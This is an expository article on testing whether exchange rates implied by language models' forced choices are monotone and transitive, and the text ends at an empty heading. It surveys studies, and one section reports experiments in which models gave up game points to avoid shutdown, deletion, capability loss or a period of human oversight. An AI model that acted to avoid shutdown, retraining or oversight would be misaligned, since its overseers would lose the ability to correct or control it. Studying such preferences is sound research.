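# Monotonicity and Transitivity Checks on Exchange Rates Implied by Language Model Choices

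## How a model's choices become exchange rates, and what consistency requires

Researchers study what large language models favour by asking a model to choose between two outcomes many times, with changing amounts. They use the answers to work out how much of one good the model treats as equal to a given amount of another. This number is an exchange rate. The method comes from economics, where experimenters have long used it on people, and the number is meaningful only if the answers meet two conditions. The choice should switch only once as the amount on offer rises (monotonicity), and the rates between different pairs of goods should be consistent with one another (transitivity). Calling a pattern of answers a preference leaves open whether the model has anything like wants.

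### From one choice to a rate

A researcher might tell a model to choose between receiving one car and receiving two bicycles, and to reply with only the label of one option. This is a forced choice because the format has no option for a tie or a refusal. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a template of this kind, which presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which one the model would prefer.

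One reply is weak evidence, because models usually generate their answers with some randomness. The researcher therefore repeats the question and records the choice probability, the share of trials in which the model chooses the bicycles. Mazeika and colleagues ask ten times in each order of the options. Ten trials give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the true probability is one half. Fifty trials reduce it to 0.07.

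Repeated sampling is sometimes unnecessary. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and a fixed rule turns those scores into probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the scores for the two labels directly in models with public weights, and fall back on repeated sampling for most commercial models. Reading the scores directly works only when the model answers in a single step, without writing out its reasoning first.

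The researcher then offers more bicycles, while the car stays the same. Suppose this stake series comes out as follows.

| Bicycles offered against one car | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 trials in which the model chooses the bicycles | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most of the model's choices favour the car when it is compared with eight or fewer bicycles, and the bicycles when there are twelve or more. The choices split evenly at ten, which is the switch point. The model is usually interpreted as treating one car as equal to ten bicycles. This is a unit rate because it holds for exactly one car.

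Real series seldom include a stake at which the choices split exactly evenly. The researcher then knows only that the switch lies between two neighbouring stakes, and must report that interval, interpolate within it or fit a curve. Mazeika and colleagues offer a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some months later, fit an S-shaped curve to the choices and read off the amount at which it passes one half. With any of these methods, the spacing of the stakes limits precision. If each stake is double the one before, the rate is uncertain by up to a factor of two even when every answer is regular. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, set a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against a sure payment that runs from 5 to 15 tokens in eleven steps, and repeat each choice fifty times. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) covers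 payments from €0.10 to €1,000 for putting up with an inconvenience and averages acceptance probabilities over five runs.

Two models can also have the same switch point but differ in how abruptly they switch. One might go from never choosing the bicycles at nine to always choosing them at eleven, while the model in the table shifts gradually over a wide range. Mikaelson and colleagues treat the sharpness of this transition as a separate property from the switch point.

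### One switch, and rates that chain

Saying that a car is worth ten bicycles assumes that the model switches only once, from the car to the bicycles, as the number of bicycles grows. Eleven bicycles are at least as good as ten, so a model that prefers ten bicycles to the car should also prefer eleven or more. For something unwelcome, such as hours of pain, the direction reverses. Suppose the model chose the car over two bicycles, the bicycles at six, the car again at eight, and the bicycles from ten onwards. Either six or ten could then be the rate, and the series gives no reason to pick one over the other. A single switch in the wrong direction, such as choosing two bicycles over the car but the car over twenty, is no better, since no sensible exchange rate would produce it. If the model never switches, the series only gives a bound on the rate, either that a car is worth more than twenty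 bicycles or that it is worth fewer than two.

Experimenters who work with people often design the form so that subjects can switch between options only once. In *I Choose For You* (2026), subjects saw a list in which the left option stayed fixed and the right one improved from row to row. Clicking the left option in one row filled in the left option for every row above it and the right option for every row below. A model that answers each stake in a separate conversation faces no such constraint, so a single switch would be an empirical result. A single switch is harder to interpret if the researcher puts the whole list into one prompt, because the model can then adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

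A small dip in the choice probability does not necessarily violate monotonicity, because twenty trials will produce some dips by chance. Formal monotonicity tests are designed to distinguish these from real dips.

The other requirement concerns several rates together. Call the car A, a bicycle B and a kettle C. The model switches from 1 A at 10 B. In a second series, one bicycle against a growing number of kettles, it switches from 1 B at 5 C. If every bicycle is worth five kettles then ten bicycles are worth fifty, so one car should be worth fifty kettles:

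rate from A to C = (rate from A to B) × (rate from B to C) = 10 × 5 = 50.

The researcher now runs the third series, a car against kettles, and the model switches at 20 C. The predicted rate is two and a half times the measured one. The chain residual is the logarithm of the predicted rate minus the logarithm of the measured one, here ln 50 − ln 20 ≈ 0.92. Perfect agreement would give zero. Because the residual uses logarithms, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give residuals of equal size.

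An agent that acted on these three rates would swap fifty kettles for ten bicycles, the bicycles for a car, and the car for twenty kettles. It would lose thirty kettles even though each trade looked acceptable by its own rates. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it as a straightforward defence of transitive preferences. The argument applies to a language model only if the model would trade in practice as it answers in a questionnaire.

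The prediction of fifty also assumes that rates stay constant as quantities change, and a chain check can mislead when they don't. The second series measured the worth of one bicycle. Ten bicycles may well be worth less than ten times as much, since few households have a use for the tenth. If a direct test found that the model's choices equate ten bicycles with twenty kettles, its answers would be consistent, with one car worth ten bicycles or twenty kettles and a single bicycle worth five kettles. So the difference between 50 and 20 could come from a rate that changes with quantity or from a real inconsistency. A further series, testing ten bicycles against a growing number of kettles, can distinguish the two. The model's choices would be inconsistent only if that series came out near fifty. Sampling error also affects the comparison, so a chained rate needs error bounds before a gap can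 count as evidence of inconsistency.

### One number for every outcome

Both requirements follow from the idea that one stable ranking lies behind all the choices. A utility function expresses such a ranking by assigning each outcome a number, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

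One way to see why is to construct the function by counting. Each outcome gets a number equal to how many outcomes in the set it is at least as good as, including itself. If the ranking is twelve bicycles, then one car, then nine bicycles, then one kettle, the four outcomes get 4, 3, 2 and 1. This works in general because of transitivity. If x is better than y, then x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. x also counts itself, which y does not, so x gets the higher number. A preference cycle, however, rules out any utility function. If the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x, the number for x would have to be greater than itself.

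For a utility function, monotonicity means that the utility of n bicycles rises with n, so it can pass the utility of one car only once. Transitivity means that if one car has the same utility as ten bicycles, and ten bicycles have the same utility as fifty kettles, then one car has the same utility as fifty kettles.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if preference is defined as choice, completeness holds automatically wherever a choice must be made. A forced-choice prompt produces an answer about cars and kettles whether or not the model has any settled way to compare them, so the informative part of the test is whether the answers are consistent with one another.

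### Allowing for noise

The model in the table chose the bicycles in 25% of trials at eight and 80% at twelve, and no fixed ranking produces split answers like these. Louis Thurstone addressed the same problem in human judgments in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the proportion of verdicts favouring one sample to calculate how far apart the typical values lie.

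This is a random utility model. Each outcome has a stable average utility, written μ, and on each trial chance adds or subtracts something, with a typical size σ. The model chooses whichever outcome comes out higher on that trial. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and is independent for the two outcomes, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts a number into the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The top of the fraction is the difference in average utility and the bottom is the combined noise. Equal averages give Φ(0), which is one half, so the switch point is the stake at which the two averages meet. If the averages differ by 1 and both σ equal 1, the model chooses the better outcome in about 76% of trials; with both σ at 0.5 it does so in about 92%. Choice probabilities therefore fix utility differences only relative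 to the noise, and Thurstone accordingly took the spread of one sample as his unit of measurement.

Buchanan and Foster use a closely related formula. They show that the rule a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each score and choosing the highest. This distribution differs slightly from Thurstone's, but two options with equal averages are still equally likely to be chosen.

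Under random utility, a cycle in single answers is not necessarily a violation, because it can arise by chance when three outcomes are close together. A cycle in majority choices is a violation, because if x beats y in most trials and y beats z in most trials, then μx is above μy and μy is above μz, so x must also beat z in most trials. Similarly, if larger offers are better on average, the majority should switch to the offer only once as the stake grows, but the probability of choosing the offer need not rise steadily. Suppose larger offers are also noisier, so that the gap in averages grows from 1 to 1.2 while the σ of the offer grows from 1 to 3 and that of the car stays at 1. The probability of choosing the offer then falls from 0.76 to 0.65 even though the offer has improved, but the majority still chooses it. A test that requires steadily rising probabilities is therefore stricter than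 one that requires a single majority switch.

### Why each pair appears in both orders

More trials reduce random error but not position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the prompt, because that bias pushes every trial the same way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the bias as most pronounced when the two options are close in quality. Options are close in quality near a switch point, which determines the exchange rate.

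Suppose we measure the model's preference for the bicycles in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing them and the probability of choosing the car. The log odds are zero at ten bicycles and rise by 0.25 with each additional bicycle, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1. If the car always comes first, it takes four more bicycles to offset the bonus, so the model switches at fourteen. If the bicycles always come first, it switches at six. A researcher who used only the first order would multiply 14 bicycles per car by 5 kettles per bicycle and predict that a car is worth seventy kettles.

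*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias is visible only when the question is asked in both orders. Averaging the two orders also corrects for it, because the bonus helps the bicycles in one order and hurts them in the other, and the switch returns to ten. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to the log odds, while Mazeika and colleagues pool the raw counts from both orders. If the labels stay in place, swapping the order changes both an option's position and its label, so it cannot show which of the two the model is responding to. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore presents both orders equally often and draws the label letters at random.

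A chooser that always takes the first option scores exactly one half after averaging over both orders, whatever the options are, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) warns that a strong position habit can mask a preference this way. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. In their example, a model choosing between a car and $3,000 picks whichever option comes first, but it takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000 in both orders. That pattern does look like indifference around $3,000. However, it only places the price of the car somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, and a score of 0.5 at $3,000 would not by itself show how wide that range is.

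### Which outcome wins, and by how much

Pairwise choices are ordinally consistent if they form a ranking without cycles, and cardinally consistent if the distances they imply between outcomes also agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. This ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. One way to find out is to offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and ask what chance of Cardiff would make it as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. An exchange rate needs no lottery because it measures the distance in units of another good.

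Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, make the distinction precise for sums of money. They ask a model what price change would make a person indifferent between two offers, and compare the direct answer with the sum of the answers along a path through intermediate offers. If the amounts agree, the ranking they imply is transitive, but the ranking can also be transitive when the amounts disagree. Exchange rates multiply along a path, but their logarithms add, as price differences do.

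An ordinal test can miss inconsistent exchange rates, as the car, the bicycle and the kettle show. In comparisons of single items, the model chooses the car over the bicycle, the bicycle over the kettle and the car over the kettle. This ranking is transitive, and it would be the same whether the car switched at twenty kettles or at fifty. But if a bicycle is worth five kettles at every quantity, comparisons of other amounts reveal a preference cycle. The model chooses thirty kettles over the car, because thirty is above the direct switch point of twenty. It chooses the car over nine bicycles, because nine is below the switch point of ten. It also chooses nine bicycles over thirty kettles, because nine bicycles are worth forty-five kettles. A test of triads will find this cycle only if it includes a number of kettles between twenty and fifty.

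## Testing for a single switch as the stake rises

If a model has transitive preferences and treats more of a good thing as better, it switches only once as the stake rises. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) base a test of language models on this argument, which they take from the philosopher Caspar Hare.

### Why a switch back implies a cycle

Let A be twelve bicycles, A+ fourteen bicycles and B one car. Suppose the model prefers A+ to A and A to B. Transitivity then requires it to prefer A+ to B. If it chooses B over A+, its preferences form a cycle. An ordinary stake series includes only the two comparisons with the car. The researcher doesn't ask the model whether fourteen bicycles are better than twelve, because the answer seems obvious.

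The argument therefore assumes both that more is better and that preferences are transitive, and a reversal shows only that at least one of these premises is false. A model might prefer twelve bicycles to fourteen if extra bicycles add no value for its purposes. It could then transitively rank twelve bicycles above the car and the car above fourteen bicycles. Buchanan and Foster test monotonicity and transitivity as separate axioms. In their investment choices, the better portfolio has a higher expected return and less risk. They point out that rationality alone does not require this ranking, since a risk-seeking investor may consistently prefer the riskier portfolio. Their monotonicity score records whether the model gives the better portfolio in a pair the higher probability, and it does not test whether choices are consistent across pairs.

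Asking the missing question shows which premise has failed. Ajayi and colleagues use "ladders", each made up of seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. They compare every version with the same thirty outside statements and with the other versions in its ladder. Each ladder has 21 pairs, or 42 questions when each pair is asked in both orders. The models in the study nearly always picked the better version in these direct comparisons. If a model does so, but also picks an outside statement over the better version and the worse version over that same outside statement, then all three parts of the cycle have been observed and transitivity has failed.

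The argument also works with a weaker first premise. If fourteen bicycles are only as good as twelve, and twelve are better than the car, then fourteen are still better than the car. So the model has no reason to switch back to the car when extra bicycles stop adding value, but only if they make the option worse.

With repeated trials, the argument applies to the majority choice, so the model can go from choosing the bicycles in 95% of trials to choosing them in 90% without creating a cycle.

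### The possible patterns

| Pattern | Majority choice at seven rising numbers of bicycles | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | car at the first four, bicycles at the last three | Between the fourth and fifth stakes |
| Multiple switching | car, car, bicycles, car, car, bicycles, bicycles | Several candidates |
| One switch in the wrong direction | bicycles at the first three, car at the last four | None |
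| No switch | car at all seven, or bicycles at all seven | A bound |

One answer at each of seven stakes gives 2⁷ = 128 possible series. Six of them switch once in the right direction, six switch once in the wrong direction, two never switch, and the other 114 switch more than once. Only the first six and the two constant series meet the requirement, so a chooser that tossed a coin at every stake would meet it about once in sixteen attempts.

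A series without a switch is consistent because nothing in it reverses, but it gives only a bound, which the researcher cannot use as a rate in a chain check. The researcher can extend the range to look for a switch, though the model may refuse however many bicycles are offered.

### Scoring a curve with a small dip

Ajayi and colleagues illustrate their main measure with a seven-point curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. We can read these as the shares of 100 trials in which a model chooses the bicycles at each of seven rising stakes. The curve rises at every step except from the fourth stake to the fifth, where it falls by 2 percentage points. It helps to also score a second curve that differs only in its fifth share, which is 0.20, making the fall 30 percentage points.

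Strict monotonicity requires every share to be at least as high as the one before it, and both curves fail this test. A model's score is the fraction of its curves that pass. With 3,000 curves per model, as in this study, a score of 70% means 900 curves contain at least one fall. The measure is easy to understand, but a two-point dip counts the same as a thirty-point one, even though chance alone could easily produce a two-point dip in 100 trials.

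Each curve has one fall between neighbouring stakes, but the size of the fall separates the two cases, at 0.02 in the first and 0.30 in the second. A fuller check compares all 21 pairs of stakes, including those that are not neighbours. In the first curve, 20 pairs are in the right order and one is reversed. Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, is the difference between these counts divided by the total number of pairs, (20 − 1)/21 ≈ 0.90.

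Another way to score a curve is to count the fewest answers that would have to change for it to pass. Here, changing two of the 700 answers is enough, for instance two at the fifth stake from the car to the bicycles. The second curve needs thirty changes. With only one answer per stake, the researcher can try every possible switch point, count the answers that disagree with it and keep the lowest count. The series car, car, bicycles, car, bicycles, bicycles, bicycles needs one change.

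Isotonic regression finds the never-falling curve that lies closest to the data, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. The procedure moves along the stakes and, wherever a share is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the share before the pair, the procedure pools that share as well, and so on. In the first curve, 0.50 and 0.48 become 0.49 and 0.49, which fits between 0.35 and 0.75, so the procedure stops there. The fitted curve is

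0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.49, 0.49, 0.75, 0.90.

Two points are each off by 0.01, so the squared differences add up to 0.0002. The squared differences between the original shares and their mean of about 0.469 add up to 0.4885. R², the proportion of the variation that the fitted curve explains, is therefore

R² = 1 − 0.0002/0.4885 ≈ 0.9996.

A curve can seem to fit very well despite a large reversal. The second curve still has an R² of 0.92, even though the share fell from one half to one fifth when the offer improved.

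Ajayi and colleagues fit both a never-falling and a never-rising curve and report the better of the two values, so a series that falls steadily as the offer improves would score a perfect 1. When a model has a high average R² and a low strict score, its curves may be rising with small dips or they may be falling. The researcher has to check the direction separately, for instance by looking at the sign of the rank correlation.

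The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an upward trend using the individual trials. It pairs every trial at a larger stake with every trial at a smaller one. A pair scores 1 if the model chose the bicycles at the larger stake and the car at the smaller, 0 if it did the opposite, and ½ if it made the same choice in both. Seven stakes with 100 trials each give 21 × 100 × 100 = 210,000 pairs, so a model that ignored the stake would have a total score of about 105,000. The first curve's total is 141,300, nearly fourteen standard deviations higher.

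| Measure | Dip to 0.48 | Dip to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Fails | Fails |
| Size of the fall between neighbouring stakes | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Pairs of stakes in the wrong order, out of 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest answers to change, out of 700 | 2 | 30 |
| Isotonic R² | 0.9996 | 0.92 |
| Trend statistic, in standard deviations above no trend | 13.7 | 12.8 |

The larger dip barely affects the trend test, which is designed to detect whether the stake matters at all. Ajayi and colleagues use it to answer the objection that a model might fail the strict test because the steps of the ladder do not affect its choices. A missing trend does not show inconsistency either. A model that chooses the car in every trial has no trend but passes the strict test. Its R² is undefined because its choices never vary.

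An exchange rate depends most on whether the curve crosses one half more than once. Both example curves pass this test because the car wins or ties at the first five stakes and the bicycles win at the last two. If the fourth share in the second curve were 0.65, the majority would switch to the bicycles, back to the car, and then to the bicycles again. The "erratic flip" rate in Ajayi and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. They label a stake as favouring one option only if a 95% confidence interval for the share lies entirely on one side of one half. With twenty trials, this requires at least fifteen choices of the same option. They call a series erratic if the labelled stakes change sides more than once. A single switch in the wrong direction would not count as erratic, so the measure also needs a check on direction.

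### What a fitted curve can hide

Many studies obtain the switch point by fitting a logistic curve, which has the equation

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x,

where P is the probability of choosing the bicycles and x is the stake. The left side is zero when P is one half, so the fitted switch point is −β₀/β₁. A straight line that is not flat crosses zero exactly once, and the fit therefore has one switch point whatever the model did.

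Suppose the bicycles' share of choices at stakes 1 to 7 is 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. The majority chooses the bicycles at stake 3, the car at stake 5 and the bicycles again at stake 6. The shares are symmetrical around stake 4, so the logistic fit puts the switch point at exactly 4, which is the only crossing where the bicycles' share falls as their number grows.

Mikaelson and colleagues use a fit of this kind. They state that their measure assumes a rising curve with one crossing, and that the estimation procedure imposes this shape. They therefore check the raw curves separately and withhold comparisons that involve a non-monotone curve. In one such case, with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the fit still returned a switch point about four tokens from the model's baseline.

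The formula gives a misleading number in two other cases. If the model switches once in the wrong direction, −β₀/β₁ is still a stake within the range, and the problem is visible only in the slope β₁, which is negative. If the model never switches, the fitted crossing usually lies outside the range. Mikaelson and colleagues move such values to the nearest end of the range, so readers can mistake a bound for an estimate.

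A test can also establish that a point of indifference exists without showing that there is only one. Buchanan and Foster test for continuity by gradually changing a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio into one that it ranks above the reference. The log odds of choosing the changing portfolio start below zero and end above it, so they must pass through zero if they move without jumps. In practice, the score is 1 if the log odds at the tested points include both positive and negative values. Buchanan and Foster note that this requires neither steady movement nor a unique crossing. The seven-stake series above would pass even though it crosses zero three times.

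### Multiple switching in people

The check comes from the price lists that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), subjects chose between two lotteries in each of ten rows. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same for both options and rose from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payment would choose A in the first four rows and B in the rest.

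Both options improve down this list, so the argument about A+ does not apply directly. A single switch follows instead from expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility u of each payment by its probability p:

EU(B) − EU(A) = p[u(3.85) − u(2.00)] − (1 − p)[u(1.60) − u(0.10)].

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, so the difference grows with p and the choice can switch only once, from A to B. The last row checks attention by offering a certain $3.85 against a certain $2.00.

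In the first round with these small payments, 28 of the 212 subjects (13%) switched back from B to A at some point, and in the last round 14 (7%) did. The rate was 8–10% when the payments were large but hypothetical. Ten choices made by coin toss would include a switch back about 99% of the time, so these subjects were far from choosing at random. Fewer than a quarter of those who switched back did so more than once, and most had a clear dividing line with a few stray answers on either side.

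For this reason Holt and Laury kept these subjects and used the total number of safe choices as the measure of risk aversion. A subject who answers A, A, A, B, A and then B five times has a total of four, and so counts as having switched after the fourth row, midway between the two places where a single change would make the answers consistent. Excluding the inconsistent subjects typically changed the averages by less than 0.2 choices. The count works well when the stray answers are close to the switch point. It is not very informative for a subject who alternates all the way down, who would get a total of five and look mildly risk averse.

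*How to deal with inconsistent choices on multiple price lists* (2019) proposes a third treatment, using inconsistency to gauge how precisely the list has measured each person. A measurement error model gives less certain estimates for people with less orderly answers. This keeps everyone in the sample without treating all the switch points as equally well known.

Some multiple switching seems to come from misunderstanding the task. In these experiments, one row drawn at random usually determines the payment. Bruner (2011), in *Multiple switching behaviour in multiple price lists*, had a script stressing this rule read aloud before subjects saw the written instructions. An earlier version, Bruner (2008), reports that the change cut multiple switching from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another. Yu, Zhang and Zuo, in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple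 price list*, also found that a nudge reduced multiple switching and improved decision quality. A few sentences about payment are unlikely to change preferences over money, so a high rate of multiple switching can result as much from the instructions as from the chooser's preferences.

These percentages can't be fairly compared with strict monotonicity scores for language models. A person answers each row once and fails by switching back to an earlier choice. A model that answers each stake many times fails the strict test if its choice share drops slightly at any point, even if its majority choice never switches back.

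### One list or separate questions

A person who sees the whole list can make their answers consistent. Holt and Laury noticed that subjects often started with the easy rows at the top and bottom and were more likely to cross out and change choices near the switch point. Some of the consistency in human price lists may therefore come from editing.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss price lists as a way for an AI system to learn its user's attitude to risk. They warn that the lists are demanding and that their order and range may influence the answers. They mention a slider as one remedy, on which the user marks a single switch point. The slider makes the task easier but rules out multiple switching in advance, as does a list that fills in the remaining rows automatically.

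Row order seems to matter less for people than one might expect. In *Probability versus Reward*, Bruner found multiple switching in 2.83% of subjects when the probabilities rose from row to row and in 9.43% when the rewards did. When the rows were in random order, which makes a single switch harder to see, the rates were slightly lower, at 0% and 7.84% respectively.

In most of their experiments, Mikaelson and colleagues ask language models about each row separately, without hinting that other rows exist. They do this to keep the range from serving as a reference point and to test whether choices are consistent without it. They also compared this format with showing all the rows together, using a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The switch point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 differed by about 1.5 tokens between the formats, while those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash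 and xAI's Grok 4.6 did not change. Older OpenAI models switched closer to the average payoff when shown all the rows together, and Mikaelson and colleagues conjecture that the list makes expected values easier to calculate. A switch point measured with a full list may therefore not predict a model's choice on a single offer.

### When switching back is reasonable

Coherent preferences can still produce a reversal when the larger stake is worse or the two stakes differ in more than amount.

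Satiation is the simplest case. A household might prefer twelve bicycles to a car but prefer the car to five hundred bicycles, because it has nowhere to put them. Its choices have two genuine switch points, one near ten bicycles and another at some much larger number, and "one car is worth ten bicycles" applies only to the lower one. The researcher can test this explanation by offering a choice between twelve bicycles and five hundred, or by adding that the household may give away any bicycles it does not want. If the model still switches back when the household can give bicycles away, satiation is no longer a good explanation.

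Ajayi and colleagues leave out outcomes about books, films and games because extra time spent on them brings diminishing returns. This exclusion is justified only if further hours become unwelcome. If the tenth hour of a game adds less than the first but still adds something, ten hours are better than nine, and a coherent chooser will not switch back.

A very large stake can also make the offer hard to believe. Suppose that 20,000 bicycles would be worth as much to the household as forty, and that the model treats the chance of delivery as one in ten. The offer is then worth about four bicycles, and choosing the car is sensible. A reversal that appears only at the highest stakes, and disappears when the prompt guarantees delivery, probably has this cause. Mikaelson and colleagues limit the payoffs in their realistic scenarios to plausible best and worst outcomes. The drawback is that some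 scenarios cover a much wider range than others relative to their average payoff.

Wording is the hardest of these problems to rule out when the steps differ in quality. Ajayi and colleagues exclude statements with no agreed direction, such as a 20% rise in the number of followers of a particular religion. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stronger and weaker versions, and GPT-5.5 judged them. The judge had to prefer the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and rank all seven in exactly the intended order. It also checked every step for unintended changes. Of 146 ladders, 100 survived. However, only nine of the 146 clearly passed the check for unintended changes, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. They acknowledge that a model may not distinguish between some neighbouring versions, in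 which case a reversal reflects the wording and not the model's preferences.

Numerical stakes avoid much of this difficulty, since replacing "twelve" with "fourteen" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. They are also the only stakes that can yield an exchange rate, because steps in quality have no units. However, Ajayi and colleagues exclude outcomes that vary only in amount, including sums of money from $1 to $100 million. Their ladders test whether preferences follow an improvement in quality, so a study of exchange rates needs its own monotonicity check on the quantities it uses. Even with numerical stakes, a change in number can alter the situation described, as when a gift of two bicycles becomes a shop's stock of two hundred.

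## How often language models switch back and forth

Studies of language models classify between 4% and 46% of stake series as irregular. Much of this spread arises because the studies define irregularity differently and use different kinds of stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, raise the intensity of a threat such as shutdown, while Ajayi and colleagues improve the description of an outcome in seven steps. *Cash or Comfort?* and the 2026 risk benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues change an amount of money, tokens or some other countable good. Only countable stakes can yield an exchange rate, so the results for money and tokens are the most relevant here, although the highest failure rates come from the other designs.

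### Points against shutdown, deletion and oversight

*Beyond Mimicry* takes its design from Keeling and colleagues (2024), who had models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. They told the models to maximise their score. In one version, choosing 3 also brought a brief pain of a stated intensity, and the experimenters looked for the intensity at which the model gave up the best score. They described the pain either with a number from 1 to 10 or with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Some models treated "extremely mild" as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". On a verbal scale, a misreading like that produces a reversal unrelated to the model's preferences.

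Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck replaced pain and pleasure with things that might matter to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 brought a penalty: less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities, shutdown, deletion or a period of human oversight. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The intensity ran from 0 (nothing would happen) to 10. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each intensity, each time in a new conversation. Testing eight models on all six versions gave 48 stake series of 550 answers each.

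In 23 of the 48 series, intensity had a statistically significant effect on how often the model took the three points. The text reports a fitted switch point between 0 and 10 in 15 of these, though the results table lists 16. Under a further classification that also uses the size and shape of the change, only five series show meaningful coherence, 17 show a weak trade-off, and 26 show no detectable trade-off.

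A series counted among the five if it had a significant effect, no reversals, and a large enough standardised difference between intensities 0–5 and 6–10. The size of that difference depends heavily on where the model switches. In the deletion version, where intensity stood for the chance of deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points only when deletion was impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them when the chance was 40% or lower and never when it was 50% or higher. Both models switched once, as sharply as the scale allows, but the standardised difference was 0.58 for Opus and 2.89 for Sonnet. Opus only just passed the threshold of 0.5 because it switched at the bottom of the scale.

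In 14 of the 26 series without a detectable trade-off, including all six for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the choice share did not change at all. A model that takes the three points at every intensity never reverses, so it passes a monotonicity test even though it shows no trade-off. Its choices imply that an extra point is worth more than avoiding the longest shutdown on the scale. That ranking may be odd, but it is consistent, and it is what the prompt asked for.

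OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also shows no detectable trade-off in any version, but its choice shares vary by 8 to 34 percentage points within a series, without a significant trend. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trades points against its own welfare, so it made sense to put both patterns in one category. A monotonicity check needs to separate them, because only the irregular choice shares reverse direction.

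### What an "unstable transition" is

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck call 22 of the 48 series (46%) unstable. Their definition uses the ten changes in choice share between neighbouring intensities and is much broader than multiple switching.

| Label | Reversals allowed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | None | Total range at least 0.15; standard deviation of the changes below 0.1 |
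| Binary switch | None | Total range at least 0.20; one change above 0.3 |
| Minimal change | Any | Every change below 0.05 |
| Unstable | Any | Everything else |

With 50 samples, one stray answer moves the share by two percentage points. A curve that drops from 100% to 0% therefore counts as unstable if one stray answer appears at intensity 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve for restricted capabilities may be close to this case. It covers the full range from 0 to 100%, and its logistic fit is steep, with a switch point of 4.58, but it is classed as weak because it counts as unstable.

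These rules can class a curve as unstable even if it never reverses. If the share falls from 100% to 0% in four equal steps, the changes vary too much for a gradual transition (their standard deviation is 0.12), and none is large enough for a binary switch. A model that ignored the intensity and took the three points with a constant probability of 90% would also nearly always be classed as unstable, because chance differences between samples of 50 would exceed the limit for minimal change.

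Any series with multiple switching would be labeled unstable, so at most 22 series can have it. The true number must be lower, because the majority choice never changes in some unstable series. For instance, the unstable curve for restricted capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 moves by only 22 percentage points in total, and the fitted probability of taking the three points stays above 75% throughout, so the majority choice can't have changed even once. The published slopes and ranges rule out a majority switch in the same way in at least seven of the 22 series, so at most 15 of the 48 series (31%) have multiple switching.

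Some of the other irregularities seem to come from the prompts' wording. At intensity zero the prompt rules the penalty out, so a model that follows it has no reason to give up points. Yet in the shutdown version, the fitted curve for GPT-4o puts the probability of taking the three points at only about 10% at intensity zero. The mention of shutdown seems to have affected the model more than the stated intensity did. The prompt about restricted capabilities also defines its scale by the length of a shutdown, apparently by mistake. The only series in the study's highest category, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, used that prompt.

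The researchers suspected that models might avoid penalties only to protect their score in later rounds, so they repeated the test with a sentence announcing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points barely changed. GPT-4o's switch point for oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82, although a final round should have made oversight matter less to its score. The repeat used only ten samples per intensity, so its estimates are less precise.

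### Seven steps from worse to better

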